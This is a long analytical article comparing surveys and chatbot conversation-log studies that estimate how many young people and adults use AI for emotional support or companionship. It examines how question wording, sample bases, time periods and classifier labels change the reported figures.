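Some respondents may be reluctant to report emotional use of chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% think they do more to help. Adults under 30 are also the age group that reports the most emotional use.

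The same health survey suggests that a single broad question may miss a lot of chatbot use. In February, 20% of adults said they use chatbots "to get medical advice". In June, Kikuchi and colleagues asked a sample from the same panel about eight specific reasons for using chatbots for health, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor, and 34% reported at least one. Use may have grown between the surveys, and not everyone would call an explanation of a lab result medical advice. But people also recognise their own behaviour more easily when given a concrete example. If Pew had asked about calming down after an argument or working out what to say to a friend, more than 12% of teenagers and 10% of adults would probably have said yes.

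## The RAND and Jed Foundation surveys: AI use when feeling sad or stressed

Pew asked about a purpose, "emotional support or advice". RAND, a research organisation, and the Jed Foundation (2026), a US non-profit that works to prevent youth suicide, asked instead about times when young people felt bad. Such questions can produce much higher figures.

McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old from Massachusetts, told NPR that she typically uses a chatbot when she is "overwhelmed with a bunch of tasks" and wants help deciding which to do first. On Pew's list she would probably say yes to schoolwork and no to emotional support, but if a researcher asked whether a chatbot had ever helped her when she felt stressed, she should say yes.

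Naming a feeling makes the question easier to answer, especially for a 12-year-old, because respondents only have to remember what they did when they felt bad, not decide whether a conversation counted as "emotional support". But the question doesn't establish what they used the chatbot for, so it can also pick up homework done in a bad mood. RAND limited this problem by asking about "advice or help" as well as feelings. The Jed Foundation's highest figure comes from a question without that limit and is about three times RAND's.

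### RAND's two surveys

McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025). They defined generative AI, gave three examples, and asked whether respondents had ever used it. They then asked whether respondents had sought "advice or help" from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said they had.

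*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey in which 1,009 people of the same ages answered a similar question, and 19.2% said yes. This time the researchers asked about "AI chatbots", named two more products and added "stressed" to the feelings. The article once quotes the phrase without "stressed", but its description of the questions and RAND's press release both include the word.

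The last row of the table multiplies the share of users by the share who used AI at least monthly.

| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI | AI chatbots |
| Examples named | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI, Meta AI |
| Feelings named | Sad, angry, nervous | Sad, angry, nervous, stressed |
| Source of respondents | RAND's panel and Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | RAND's panel only |
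| Took part, of those invited | 1,058 of 2,125 | 1,009 of 1,727 |
| Had sought advice or help | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| – Among those aged 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| At least monthly, share of users | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| At least monthly, share of everyone | 8.6% | 8.2% |

The researchers used the phrase "mental health advice" in both titles to summarize these answers. For the questions, they chose everyday words that 12-year-olds would understand, and they did not ask about diagnoses. The published figures for seeking mental health advice therefore include a boy who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down after an argument with his brother.

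### How much of the rise is real

RAND announced in a press release that use had risen "by more than 40% over the past year". RAND called the earlier survey "similar" and did not mention the change in the question, although McBain and colleagues acknowledge "slightly different wording" in their article. The article also dates the first survey to 2024, but the two surveys were actually only eight or nine months apart. If the whole rise were real, use would have grown even faster than the release implies.

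The 6.1-percentage-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 4 points, based on a rough calculation that allows for the weighting.

A small part of the rise comes from a change in the ages of the respondents. After weighting, children aged 12 to 14 made up 30% of the first sample but 20% of the second, and they are the least likely to use chatbots this way. In November about 10% of them had done so, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 24% of those aged 18 to 21. With the first survey's mix of ages, the November figure would have been about 18%, so the change in ages accounts for roughly one of the six percentage points.

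The change of panel could have raised or lowered the figure. The simplest check would be to leave out the KnowledgePanel respondents and compare results from RAND's own panel at both dates.

Each change in wording probably raised the November figure. "Stressed" covers exams, deadlines and overwork, which many teenagers would not describe as making them sad, angry or nervous. Naming Character.AI and Meta AI may have helped some respondents remember using a chatbot. "AI chatbot" is also a more familiar term than "generative AI", which some younger children may not have connected with the app on their phone, even after reading a definition.

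The age breakdown fits this last explanation. The share of under-18s who had sought advice or help, calculated by subtraction, doubled from about 8% to about 16%, while the share of those aged 18 to 21 hardly changed. But the increase could also reflect younger teenagers catching up with older ones. The first survey's figure for young adults is uncertain because it is based on only 147 people.

The frequency figures are the best reason for caution about the rise. The share of all young people who sought advice or help at least monthly did not increase; it was 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. The entire increase was among people who did so less often, who went from 4.5% to 11% of all young people. More inclusive wording would have this effect, because it mainly adds people whose use was slight or borderline. Real growth would also have this effect if many people had tried a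 chatbot once or twice without making a habit of it. Both surveys asked whether respondents had *ever* done this, so someone who tried it only once, in April, would still count in November.

Some of the rise is probably real, since chatbots were spreading quickly in 2025. The two surveys don't provide evidence that regular use grew, but their samples may have been too small to detect an increase of two or three points.

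### How often, and who knows

In November, 26.3% of users sought advice or help at least once a month but not weekly, 10.8% did so weekly, and 5.8% did so daily or almost daily. The other 57% hardly ever did. The daily or almost daily users make up roughly one in 90 people aged 12 to 21, so someone could accurately quote either "one in five" (all users) or "one in 90" (daily users) from the same survey.

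The release compares the 19.2% with the 19.8% of young people who receive counselling from a mental health professional. McBain and colleagues took the counselling figure from other research and warn that the two measures are not equivalent. A course of counselling also involves much more than asking ChatGPT a question on one bad night. The comparison could therefore easily mislead readers into thinking that chatbots have become as important as therapists.

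While 63% of users had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Most users hardly ever sought advice from a chatbot, so some may have thought it not worth mentioning rather than wanted to keep it private. McBain and colleagues know of no comparable figures on how many young people tell their parents about help from human professionals, so it is hard to tell whether 63% is unusually high.

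For measuring emotional use, how few users tell an adult matters more than why they don't. If 16.4% of users told a trusted adult, only about 3% of all young people both sought this kind of advice and told such an adult about it. A survey of parents or doctors that relied on what young people had told them would miss most of the behaviour.

RAND's figures are only a little higher than Pew's for similar ages. In RAND's survey, about 16% of those aged 12 to 17 had sought advice or help from a chatbot when upset, compared with 12% of those aged 13 to 17 in Pew's survey the same autumn. Among young adults, it was 24% for ages 18 to 21 in RAND's survey and 20% for ages 18 to 29 in Pew's. Mentioning feelings in the question seems to add a few percentage points, as long as the question also says what the person wanted from the chatbot.

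### Three answers from the same students

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the Jed Foundation collected answers from more than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 US schools and school districts. It previewed the results at a briefing for congressional staff in July 2026. Four in five students used some type of AI, and more than half used it for academic work. The preview also had three figures that a journalist might use for emotional or companion use:

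- Nearly 3 in 5 students used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.
- Nearly a third used it for relationship or problem-solving advice.
- More than 1 in 10 talked to it for companionship.

The same students, surveyed in the same months, therefore give figures of nearly 60%, about 30% and just over 10%. The figures differ because one covers the circumstances in which students used AI, another the kind of advice they wanted, and the third whether they wanted company. Differences in sampling, date or country can't explain the gaps, though they might when two organisations report different figures.

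Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old from Texas, told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was clearly using AI when stressed, but he wasn't looking for a companion, and it is debatable whether he wanted "problem-solving advice." He also uses chatbots to write practice questions for tests. If he did that while worried about a test, he could truthfully report using AI when stressed, even though he wanted chemistry questions, not comfort.

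The highest figure is so large that it suggests a good deal of ordinary use is included. If four in five students use AI and nearly three in five use it when upset, then almost three-quarters of AI users use it when upset, about as many as use it for academic work. Comfort is unlikely to be as common a reason for using a chatbot as homework, but most teenagers who use AI could easily have used it on a stressful day.

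The foundation also found that high school students were more likely than middle school students to use AI overall, but middle school students were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. If the question had captured only everyday use that happened during a bad mood, high school students should have had the higher rate on both measures. So some of the 3 in 5 probably did turn to AI because of how they felt.

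The foundation treats using AI "for emotional or mental health support" and using it "when experiencing difficult emotions" as separate behaviours. Students who did either had poorer mental health on average and were lonelier. The share who used AI for emotional support would be the natural comparison for Pew's 12%, but the foundation gives no percentage for it in its July preview. People who quote the 3 in 5 as a measure of emotional support are using a figure for a behaviour the foundation counted separately.

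### Partner schools and a Canadian comparison

All 21 schools and districts were enrolled in the foundation's programmes, which support schools' work on mental health, substance misuse and suicide prevention. The Jed Foundation's *JED Issues 2026 Alert on Technology, Policy, and Economic Trends* reports nearly 1,500 partner schools and organisations, so the survey covered a small share even of the foundation's partners.

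A school that joins such a programme may differ from others in ways that affect the answers. It may have joined after a suicide or because staff were worried about students. Its students may also have had lessons about recognising and talking about their feelings, which could make them more willing to report distress, or more likely to take it to a counsellor instead of a chatbot. Nobody can tell from the foundation's figures alone which of these effects is larger.

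The large sample does not solve this problem, and it adds less precision than it seems to. A simple random sample of 5,500 people would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. But students at one school share teachers, friends and rules about AI, so each extra student from the same school adds less information. The survey had about 260 students per school or district. If only 2% of the variation in answers were between these sites, survey statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (260 − 1) × 0.02, or about 6.2. The 5,500 students would then be worth roughly 890 chosen independently, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

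A much larger Canadian school survey gives some idea of how much an unusually troubled group of students could raise the result. University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 at four Ontario school boards between May 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 8,408 (21%) had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice on getting along with friends, relatives or other people. The researchers called this "affective" use and measured it separately from "functional" use for school, according to Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids*.

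The Ontario question named more purposes than Pew's, explicitly including advice about friends and family. This probably helps explain why the Ontario figure is well above Pew's 12%, although the Ontario students were younger, with an average age of about 13 according to The White Hatter, a Canadian online safety blog. Common Sense Media's 2026 question about "feelings or personal problems" was broader still, and about 32% of all the US children surveyed said yes. The figures in these surveys are all well below 60%.

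Students who used AI for emotional reasons were about twice as likely as other students to have serious emotional problems, as the Ontario researchers defined them (57.7% versus 29.2%). In a group of 100 students, about 12 of the 21 emotional users and 23 of the 79 others would have such problems. About a third of the 35 students with serious problems would therefore have used AI for emotional reasons, compared with about one in seven of the other 65.

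Even if every student in the Jed Foundation's schools had been as troubled as the worst-off third in Ontario, we would expect only about a third of them, not three-fifths, to report emotional use when asked a question like Ontario's. This assumes that Canadian and American students behave similarly, which is uncertain. Still, the choice of schools is unlikely to explain most of the three-fifths, and the wording of the question is a better explanation.

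### Conflicting totals for the Jed survey

By the end of October 2026, five different totals from the Jed Foundation's survey were in circulation. The foundation announced its full findings in *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). The next day, NPR's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported a total of four out of five. NPR covered the findings again two days later, with other numbers.

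| Date in 2026 | Source | Behaviour | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | The Jed Foundation | Using some type of AI | 4 in 5 |
| July 23 | The Jed Foundation | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 3 in 5 |
| October 27 | The Jed Foundation | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
| October 28 | Chatterjee | Using chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support | Four out of five |
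| October 30 | NPR | Having used an AI chatbot | 90% |
| October 30 | NPR | Using one as a companion, or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

The Jed Foundation's two figures for AI use when upset are consistent, since "nearly 3 in 5" is also "more than half". The October release added "overwhelmed" to the list of feelings, perhaps only because the July preview had shortened the list.

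NPR's "four out of five" looks like a mistake. That share is hardly plausible for schoolwork and emotional support, since only a little over half of the same students used AI for academic work. It matches the July total for any AI use, so NPR most likely reported that total as if it covered only those two uses.

NPR's later "nearly two-thirds" is easier to reconcile with the foundation's results. It covers companionship as well as use when upset. If nearly 60% of students used chatbots when upset and a little over 10% used them for companionship, then between about 60% and 70% did at least one. NPR may instead have given a share of chatbot users. For example, 58% of all students would be 64% of the 90% who had used a chatbot. Both explanations fit the arithmetic, so the figure could well be correct but not mean what a reader would assume.

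The sentence is also ambiguous about schoolwork. NPR reported that nearly two-thirds use chatbots "both for schoolwork and as companions" or when upset, which could mean that the same students do both or that about two-thirds do each. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who commented on the findings, seems to have understood it the second way. She said that roughly as many children use the technology for homework as for emotional support or help with coping.

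The 90% is harder to explain because chatbots are one type of AI, so the share who have used a chatbot should not be larger than the 4 in 5 who use "some type of AI". Both figures could be right if the July figure covered current use and the October figure covered any past use. NPR also gave the students' ages as 9 to 17, but most American children in middle and high school are at least 11. NPR may have taken this age range by mistake from the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey, which it reported in the same article.

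Anyone quoting the survey is safest using the July wording, that nearly 3 in 5 students at schools in the foundation's programmes have used AI when sad, stressed or lonely. "Three in five teenagers use AI for emotional support" describes a different behaviour and a different population.

### Surgo Health's 12% and its two bases

In October and November 2025, Surgo Health, a US company that studies access to healthcare, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 about AI. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* presents the part of the research that the foundation and the company did together, which covers how AI fits into young people's search for help. The best-known result is that 12% used generative AI for their mental health, but the partners have given two different descriptions of the group on which that percentage is based.

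The press release from Surgo Health and its partners gives the 12% as a share of young people who report mental health struggles. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes the national sample, then reports that "twelve percent of the young people" used generative AI for their mental health, without mentioning struggles. The MindSite News headline, *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, also omits this condition. A note to a reprint of the MindSite article likewise gives the 12% as a share of young people, but says they used AI "primarily" for support with their mental health challenges, which is a narrower behaviour.

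If the 12% is a share of all 1,340 respondents, it represents about 160 people. If the base included only respondents who reported struggles, and they made up half the sample, it would represent about 80 people, or 6% of the sample.

The release is more likely to be right because it comes from the company that ran the survey and states a specific condition that a writer would be unlikely to invent. Leaving out such a condition when shortening a sentence is a common mistake in reporting percentages. *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) also describes the users as young people who had mental health problems, but this would be true of most of them under either base.

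The 12% figure seems low if it covers only young people who are struggling, which is some evidence for the broader base. Among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health, 27.7% told McBain and colleagues that they had sought a chatbot's advice or help when upset. But using AI "for mental health" sounds more serious than asking for help when stressed, so a lower figure would not be surprising even in that group. Until the base is certain, it is risky to quote the result as "1 in 8 young people", and it should not be compared with RAND's 1 in 5 as though both were shares of all young people.

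## Surveys of adults and young adults over a day, a week or a year

In the AI Security Institute's survey of UK adults, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. All three figures come from the same people answering one question about frequency, so the eightfold gap between the yearly and daily figures is due only to how often people had to use AI this way to be counted.

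Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults for the survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the UK census on age, gender and race (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The survey came just before an experiment on attachment to AI in spring 2025. Participants were to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, at £12 an hour plus bonuses.

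### What "emotional purposes" covers

Participants reported how often they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, on a seven-point scale from "Every day" to "Never". The institute calls all three "emotional purposes", but the term doesn't fit social interaction well. Social interaction could include trading jokes with ChatGPT or chatting to a smart speaker while cooking, and Kirk and colleagues included voice assistants among the products people could say they had used. The 33% should therefore be higher than a figure for emotional support alone.

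The summary of the AI Security Institute's report gives the result as "over a third of UK citizens", but the survey found 33%, which is slightly under a third.

The survey's 5% figure for products designed for companionship is a share of the 33% of participants who had used AI for company, support or social interaction. It can't be a share of all participants, because the same breakdown gives 68% for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 33% had used any AI in this way. About 1.7% of all participants had therefore used a companion product for these purposes.

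The recruitment method probably raised the 33% figure. People who dislike AI are unlikely to sign up for a month of talking to it, and matching the sample to the census on age, gender and race doesn't correct for that. This matters because the odds of having used AI for these purposes were 11 times as high among heavy AI users as among others. In an invented example that fits both figures, heavy users make up 30% of the sample, and 70% of them have used AI for these purposes, compared with 17.5% of the others. If heavy users were only 15% of the UK population, the same rates would give a national figure of about 25%.

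The results by age also suggest that the older participants were unusual. In the UK survey, the odds of having used AI this way fell by about 2% with each year of age, so the odds at 70 would be roughly 40% of those at 25. In Pew Research Center's survey of US adults, the odds of using a chatbot for emotional support among people over 65 were about a twelfth of those among people under 30. Pensioners who do paid research tasks online are probably more comfortable with AI than most people their age. The comparison is rough, because the UK estimate may already account for how much each person used AI.

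### What each period is good for

The share of people who used AI this way in the past week can be larger than the share who do so weekly, because it also includes some occasional users. If the UK survey's weekly users did so once a week and less frequent users did so once a month, the people using AI for these purposes in any given week would include all the daily and weekly users and about a quarter of the rest. They would make up between 14% and 17% of participants, depending on whether the 8% who were weekly users includes the 4% who were daily users. On any given day the share would be 5% or 6%, and most of those people would be daily users.

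The period a question covers can also change what people think it is about. In his 1999 article on self-reports, Norbert Schwarz explains that people asked how often they were angry last year tend to think of serious episodes, while people asked about last week include minor irritations. Someone asked about emotional support from AI over a year may similarly think of a divorce or a bereavement and forget a complaint about work. If so, a yearly total would miss some use that a weekly question would pick up. The three UK figures can be compared with each other because everyone answered the same question.

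A yearly figure is the most useful for planning safeguards that have to work the first time, such as directing a suicidal person to a helpline. That person may confide in a chatbot only once, so a count of weekly users would probably miss them. Figures for "ever" using a chatbot this way also include one-time users, but they are poor for tracking trends because they still count people who have stopped.

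Weekly figures are better for studying habits, such as whether people who talk to chatbots see less of their friends. Daily figures are the most relevant to dependence. If the sample represented the country, the 4% who were daily users would correspond to roughly two million adults, but the survey included only about 80 of them, too few to show reliably how daily users differ by age or sex.

A question about chatbot use yesterday would rely least on memory and be easiest to compare with company records, which log use by date. But it would miss most occasional users, so researchers would need a large sample to learn anything about them.

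### AI companions in a second UK survey

In December 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,000 UK adults, with partial funding from the AI Security Institute. Their report, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), found that 20.2% had ever used an AI companion. It gives character-based platforms such as Replika and Character.AI as examples of AI companions.

The researchers published the frequencies as shares of companion users. The last column of the table converts them to shares of everyone surveyed.

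| Use of AI companions | Share of companion users | Share of all adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ever | 100% | 20.2% |
| Only once or twice | 31.1% | 6.3% |
| About once a week | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Several times a week | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Daily | 7.6% | 1.5% |

The last three rows add up to about 9% of adults using an AI companion at least weekly. That is about five times the 1.7% who had used a companion product for company, support or social interaction in the whole year before the AI Security Institute's survey. The surveys were about eight months apart, so growth in use is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

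Part of the gap comes from whom the researchers counted. Kirk and colleagues reported products only for people who had used AI for company, support or social interaction, so someone who used Character.AI only to play out a detective story might be missing from their figure but would count in the Oxford survey. Some Oxford respondents may also have counted ordinary chatbots, since Replika and Character.AI were only examples. Pew found that 3% of US adults use Character.AI, so it would be surprising if dedicated companion apps were several times as popular in Britain.

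The Oxford researchers also found that 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them for personal or emotional support. Their examples were talking through problems and getting help with decisions. The second example is broad and could include practical decisions, such as which boiler to buy. The 31% also has a much narrower base than the AI Security Institute's 33%, which is a share of all participants, including people who never use AI.

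The institute announced the findings under the headline *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, but one survey can't show an increase. Florence Enock, the report's lead author, was more cautious, calling the study a "starting point" for understanding trends.

### "Companionship" in US polls

In July 2025, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 1,437 American adults about eight uses of AI, with a margin of error of 3.6 points (AP-NORC, 2025). The respondents came from NORC's probability panel (AP-NORC, *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*). Companionship was the least common of the eight uses. According to The Lowdown Blog (2025), 16% of adults had used AI for companionship, as had 25% of those under 30, while 60% had used it to search for information.

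Seven months later, Pew found that 4% of US adults, and 7% of those under 30, used chatbots for companionship. Both organisations used probability panels and the word "companionship", so neither a volunteer sample nor a different name for the behaviour explains the fourfold gap. More people were using chatbots by the time of Pew's survey, so its figure should have been higher.

The most likely explanation for the difference is the period each question covered. AP-NORC counted anyone who had ever used AI for companionship, while Pew asked adults whether they "ever use" chatbots for it, which may have left out people who had tried it and stopped. AP-NORC also asked about AI, which can include voice assistants, and Pew asked only about chatbots. The published results can't show how much each difference contributed.

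AP-NORC's 16% for companionship is also hard to compare with Pew's 10% for emotional support. Comparing them would make companionship seem more common than emotional support, but Pew found the opposite.

A more recent US survey has a category that is harder to interpret. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult internet users, rather than of all adults, have "significant" emotional or social dealings with AI. "Significant" implies more than minimal use, but people will disagree about how much more.

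One of the survey's questions was "Do you consider AI to be a friend?", and some respondents explained their answers in writing. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* includes examples of these explanations. One person wrote that AI is like a friend because it understands and advises them, and helps with emails, their résumé and job applications. Another said it is always on standby to help, but that "it's not a relationship". People who chose to write an explanation may not be typical, but these answers suggest that some people call AI a friend partly because it is useful, while others who find it just as useful would not.

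### Young people in 16 countries

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of friendship among people aged 15 to 22. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% of respondents had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000 and the Russian newspaper Век's *Исследование* (2026) puts it at 15,925, a difference too small to affect the percentages.

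The 68% is a poor measure of emotional support, because advice can also be about exams, money or trainers. When Pew asked only about "emotional support or advice", the figure for adults under 30 was 20%.

Gault describes the 33% first as young people who "had an AI companion" and later as those who used AI as a companion. Having a companion suggests a lasting relationship with a particular character, whereas someone could use ChatGPT as a companion for a single train journey. The second description is safer to quote because it doesn't imply a lasting relationship.

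Only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Nearly half of the young Americans, Canadians and Britons had used it no more than a few times in the past month. In those three countries, at least, AI can be a regular companion for only a minority of young people.

The countries differed even more in how people rated their relationships with AI companions. Almost half of the Australians who had a companion called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. Some of the difference may arise because respondents in some cultures avoid the ends of a rating scale more than others do.

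Translation could affect both the ratings and the 33%, because "companion" has no neutral equivalent in several of these countries' languages. The Italian *compagno* can mean a classmate, a romantic partner or a political comrade. In Brazil, *companheiro* commonly means a live-in partner. The Polish *towarzysz* was the standard form of address between Communist Party members, and the Japanese borrowing *konpanion* often means a hostess hired for an event. Translators can avoid these words by describing the behaviour, for example as talking to AI for company, but then people in different countries are answering slightly different questions. Comparisons between Australia, Britain and the United States avoid this problem because they need no translation.

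The researchers advise caution in comparing ratings of AI companions with ratings of human friends, because young people may expect different things from each. A teenager might rate a chatbot highly for answering at 3 a.m. and rate a friend lower for forgetting a birthday, without preferring the chatbot. People who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but the researchers say their results can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

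An earlier survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, produced a similar result across 11 countries. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The two surveys could agree even if both figures are too high, because young people in both may have applied the word "companion" too broadly in the same way.

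### Whether adults differ from adolescents

Kirk and colleagues cite reports of AI companionship "as high as 70% among U.S. teens" in the introduction to their study. Their own figure for UK adults is 33%, so teenagers look about twice as likely to use AI for company. The gap mostly disappears when the teenage figure comes from a question about discussing feelings instead of one about using companions. The table compares the UK survey with Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of US children, with the US figures recalculated as shares of all the children surveyed, including those who don't use AI.

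| | UK adults, 2025 | US children aged 9 to 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | Discussing feelings or personal problems |
| At all | 33% (past year) | 32% (ever) |
| At least weekly | 8% to 12% | 11% |
| Daily | 4% | 4% |

The surveys differ too much for the close match between adults and children to be reliable. The adults answered a broader question, and their sample probably included too many AI enthusiasts, so a fairer comparison might put them below the children. But the children answered almost a year later, when more people were using AI, which may have raised their figure. The results in the table still make it doubtful that emotional use is mainly a habit of the young.

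Surveys that ask teenagers and adults similar questions are better evidence of how use differs by age. RAND and Pew both found that emotional use was more common among young adults than teenagers, and Pew found little of it among people aged 50 and over. The difference between younger and older adults is therefore larger than the difference between adults and teenagers, but an average for all adults hides it.

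No published pair of surveys allows a fair comparison of companion use. Common Sense Media found that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions at least once, and the Oxford researchers found that 20.2% of UK adults had. Both surveys named Replika and Character.AI. But Common Sense Media also told the teenagers that ChatGPT counts if they use it as a companion, which could account for much of the gap.

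Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab could probably fill part of this gap with the data they already have. Their respondents were aged 15 to 22, so reporting the 33% figure separately for those under 18 and those 18 or older would compare adolescents with young adults on the same question. The lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) covers nearly 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. If any of its questions match Gallup's, the comparison could start at age 13, at least for the United States and Brazil.

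## Conversation records at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI can measure use from their records of what people type to Claude and ChatGPT. In these records, 2.9% of Claude conversations are affective and 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships or personal reflection, which is much lower than most survey results. These are percentages of conversations and messages, so the share of users who have such exchanges could still be large.

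Anthropic and OpenAI measure chatbot use in much the same way. They draw a random sample, remove details that could identify people, and have a language model label each conversation or message according to written instructions. Researchers see the totals but don't read the chats themselves.

Writing these instructions involves many of the same choices as writing a survey question. Pew randomized the order of the purposes it listed for teenagers, and Anthropic did the same with its list of categories. Pollsters also have to choose between "pick one" and "select all that apply", and Anthropic and OpenAI chose differently. The wording can also be wrong. While running an analysis for researchers at Oxford in 2026, Anthropic discarded all the results from one question because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made them misleading.

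### How Anthropic defined an affective conversation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude, labelled the conversations in Anthropic's 2025 study. The model's instructions are in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025).

Haiku first judged whether the main purpose of a conversation was to generate content, such as a social media post, a cover letter or a short story. Anthropic set those conversations aside because it regards them as using Claude as a tool. Haiku then sorted the others into these categories, choosing as many as applied:

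- **Counselling:** help with emotional difficulties or personal problems, including problems with marriage, education or work.
- **Coaching:** help with personal growth and wellbeing, but not with business, sport or technical tasks.
- **Interpersonal advice:** guidance on relationships, communication and social skills.
- **Companionship:** conversations in which the person seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection.
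- **Romantic role-play** and **sexual role-play**, as two separate categories.

Everything else went under "other", including requests for help with comforting messages to other people.

Of the 4.5 million conversations, 131,484 (2.9%) counted as affective, most of them interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic and sexual role-play less than 0.1%. The 2.9% figure therefore mainly measures requests for advice, and it includes questions about how to get on with a difficult colleague even when the person asking is calm.

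Anthropic began excluding content creation after its categories picked up sample assessment reports and advertisements for coaching businesses in a pilot. Keeping these would have inflated the result, but the exclusion probably also removed some personal conversations, such as a widow's request for a story about her husband coming home. The 2.9% is a share of all 4.5 million conversations, including the excluded ones. If a third of the 4.5 million were content creation, affective conversations would make up about 4.4% of the rest.

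To be counted, role-play conversations also had to include at least four messages from the user. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, so many attempts probably end before the fourth message. The figure of less than 0.1% measures how much of this role-play takes place on Claude, not how many people want it.

Anthropic also tested whether its categories missed other emotional conversations. It had Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user, again leaving out content creation. The affective categories covered 86% of the conversations Claude judged significant. The rest were often requests for medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic excludes on purpose. Adding them would raise the 2.9% to about 3.4% at most, so this choice of definition has little effect on the estimate.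 The test isn't fully independent, because Claude made both judgements, and it can't show how many emotional conversations the content-creation rule removed.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Three people checked Haiku's labels for 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by submitting feedback. They agreed with Haiku on 93.9% of decisions about content creation and 84.3% of decisions about the type of affective conversation. Some of the disagreements may not affect the 2.9% figure, because a conversation counts as affective whether it is labelled coaching or counselling.

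Agreement rates can still hide a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose Haiku missed a fifth of affective conversations and wrongly labelled 1% of other conversations as affective. A true share of 2.4% would then be measured as 2.9%, and a third of the conversations counted would be false positives. If Haiku missed a fifth but produced no false positives, a result of 2.9% would mean a true share of 3.6%. A check of 100 conversations is too small to distinguish these cases.

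Most companionship conversations were also labelled as interpersonal advice, as were most conversations in every other category except sexual role-play. A rule allowing only one label per conversation could therefore have made companionship look even rarer.

Allowing several labels is especially useful for long conversations that turn from counselling or coaching into companionship, because a model reading the whole conversation can label it as both. But Haiku could miss companionship when someone talked to Claude for company every evening in short chats about television or dinner, because it read each chat separately and each one looks trivial on its own.

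### The ChatGPT working paper

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard used a different set of labels, with a model assigning each message to one of 24 topics. The data came from 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Greetings and small talk made up about 2%.

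cipherself's *openai-classifier-prompts* (2025), a programmer's copy of the instructions, includes a short definition and several examples for each topic. "Relationships and personal reflection" covers personal reflections and advice on relationships and feelings. The next table shows which topics some requests would fall under. The last column is an interpretation of Anthropic's definitions, except for the comforting message, which is mentioned in Anthropic's instructions.

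| Request | OpenAI's topic | Affective under Anthropic's definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that you feel worried | Relationships and personal reflection | Probably |
| Ideas for a tenth wedding anniversary | Relationships and personal reflection | Doubtful |
| Tips for reducing stress | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Probably |
| Asking ChatGPT to be your AI girlfriend | Games and role-play | Yes, if it goes on long enough |
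| Describing your day and asking about the chatbot's | Greetings and small talk | Only if you seem to want company |
| A comforting message to send to a friend | Personal writing | No |

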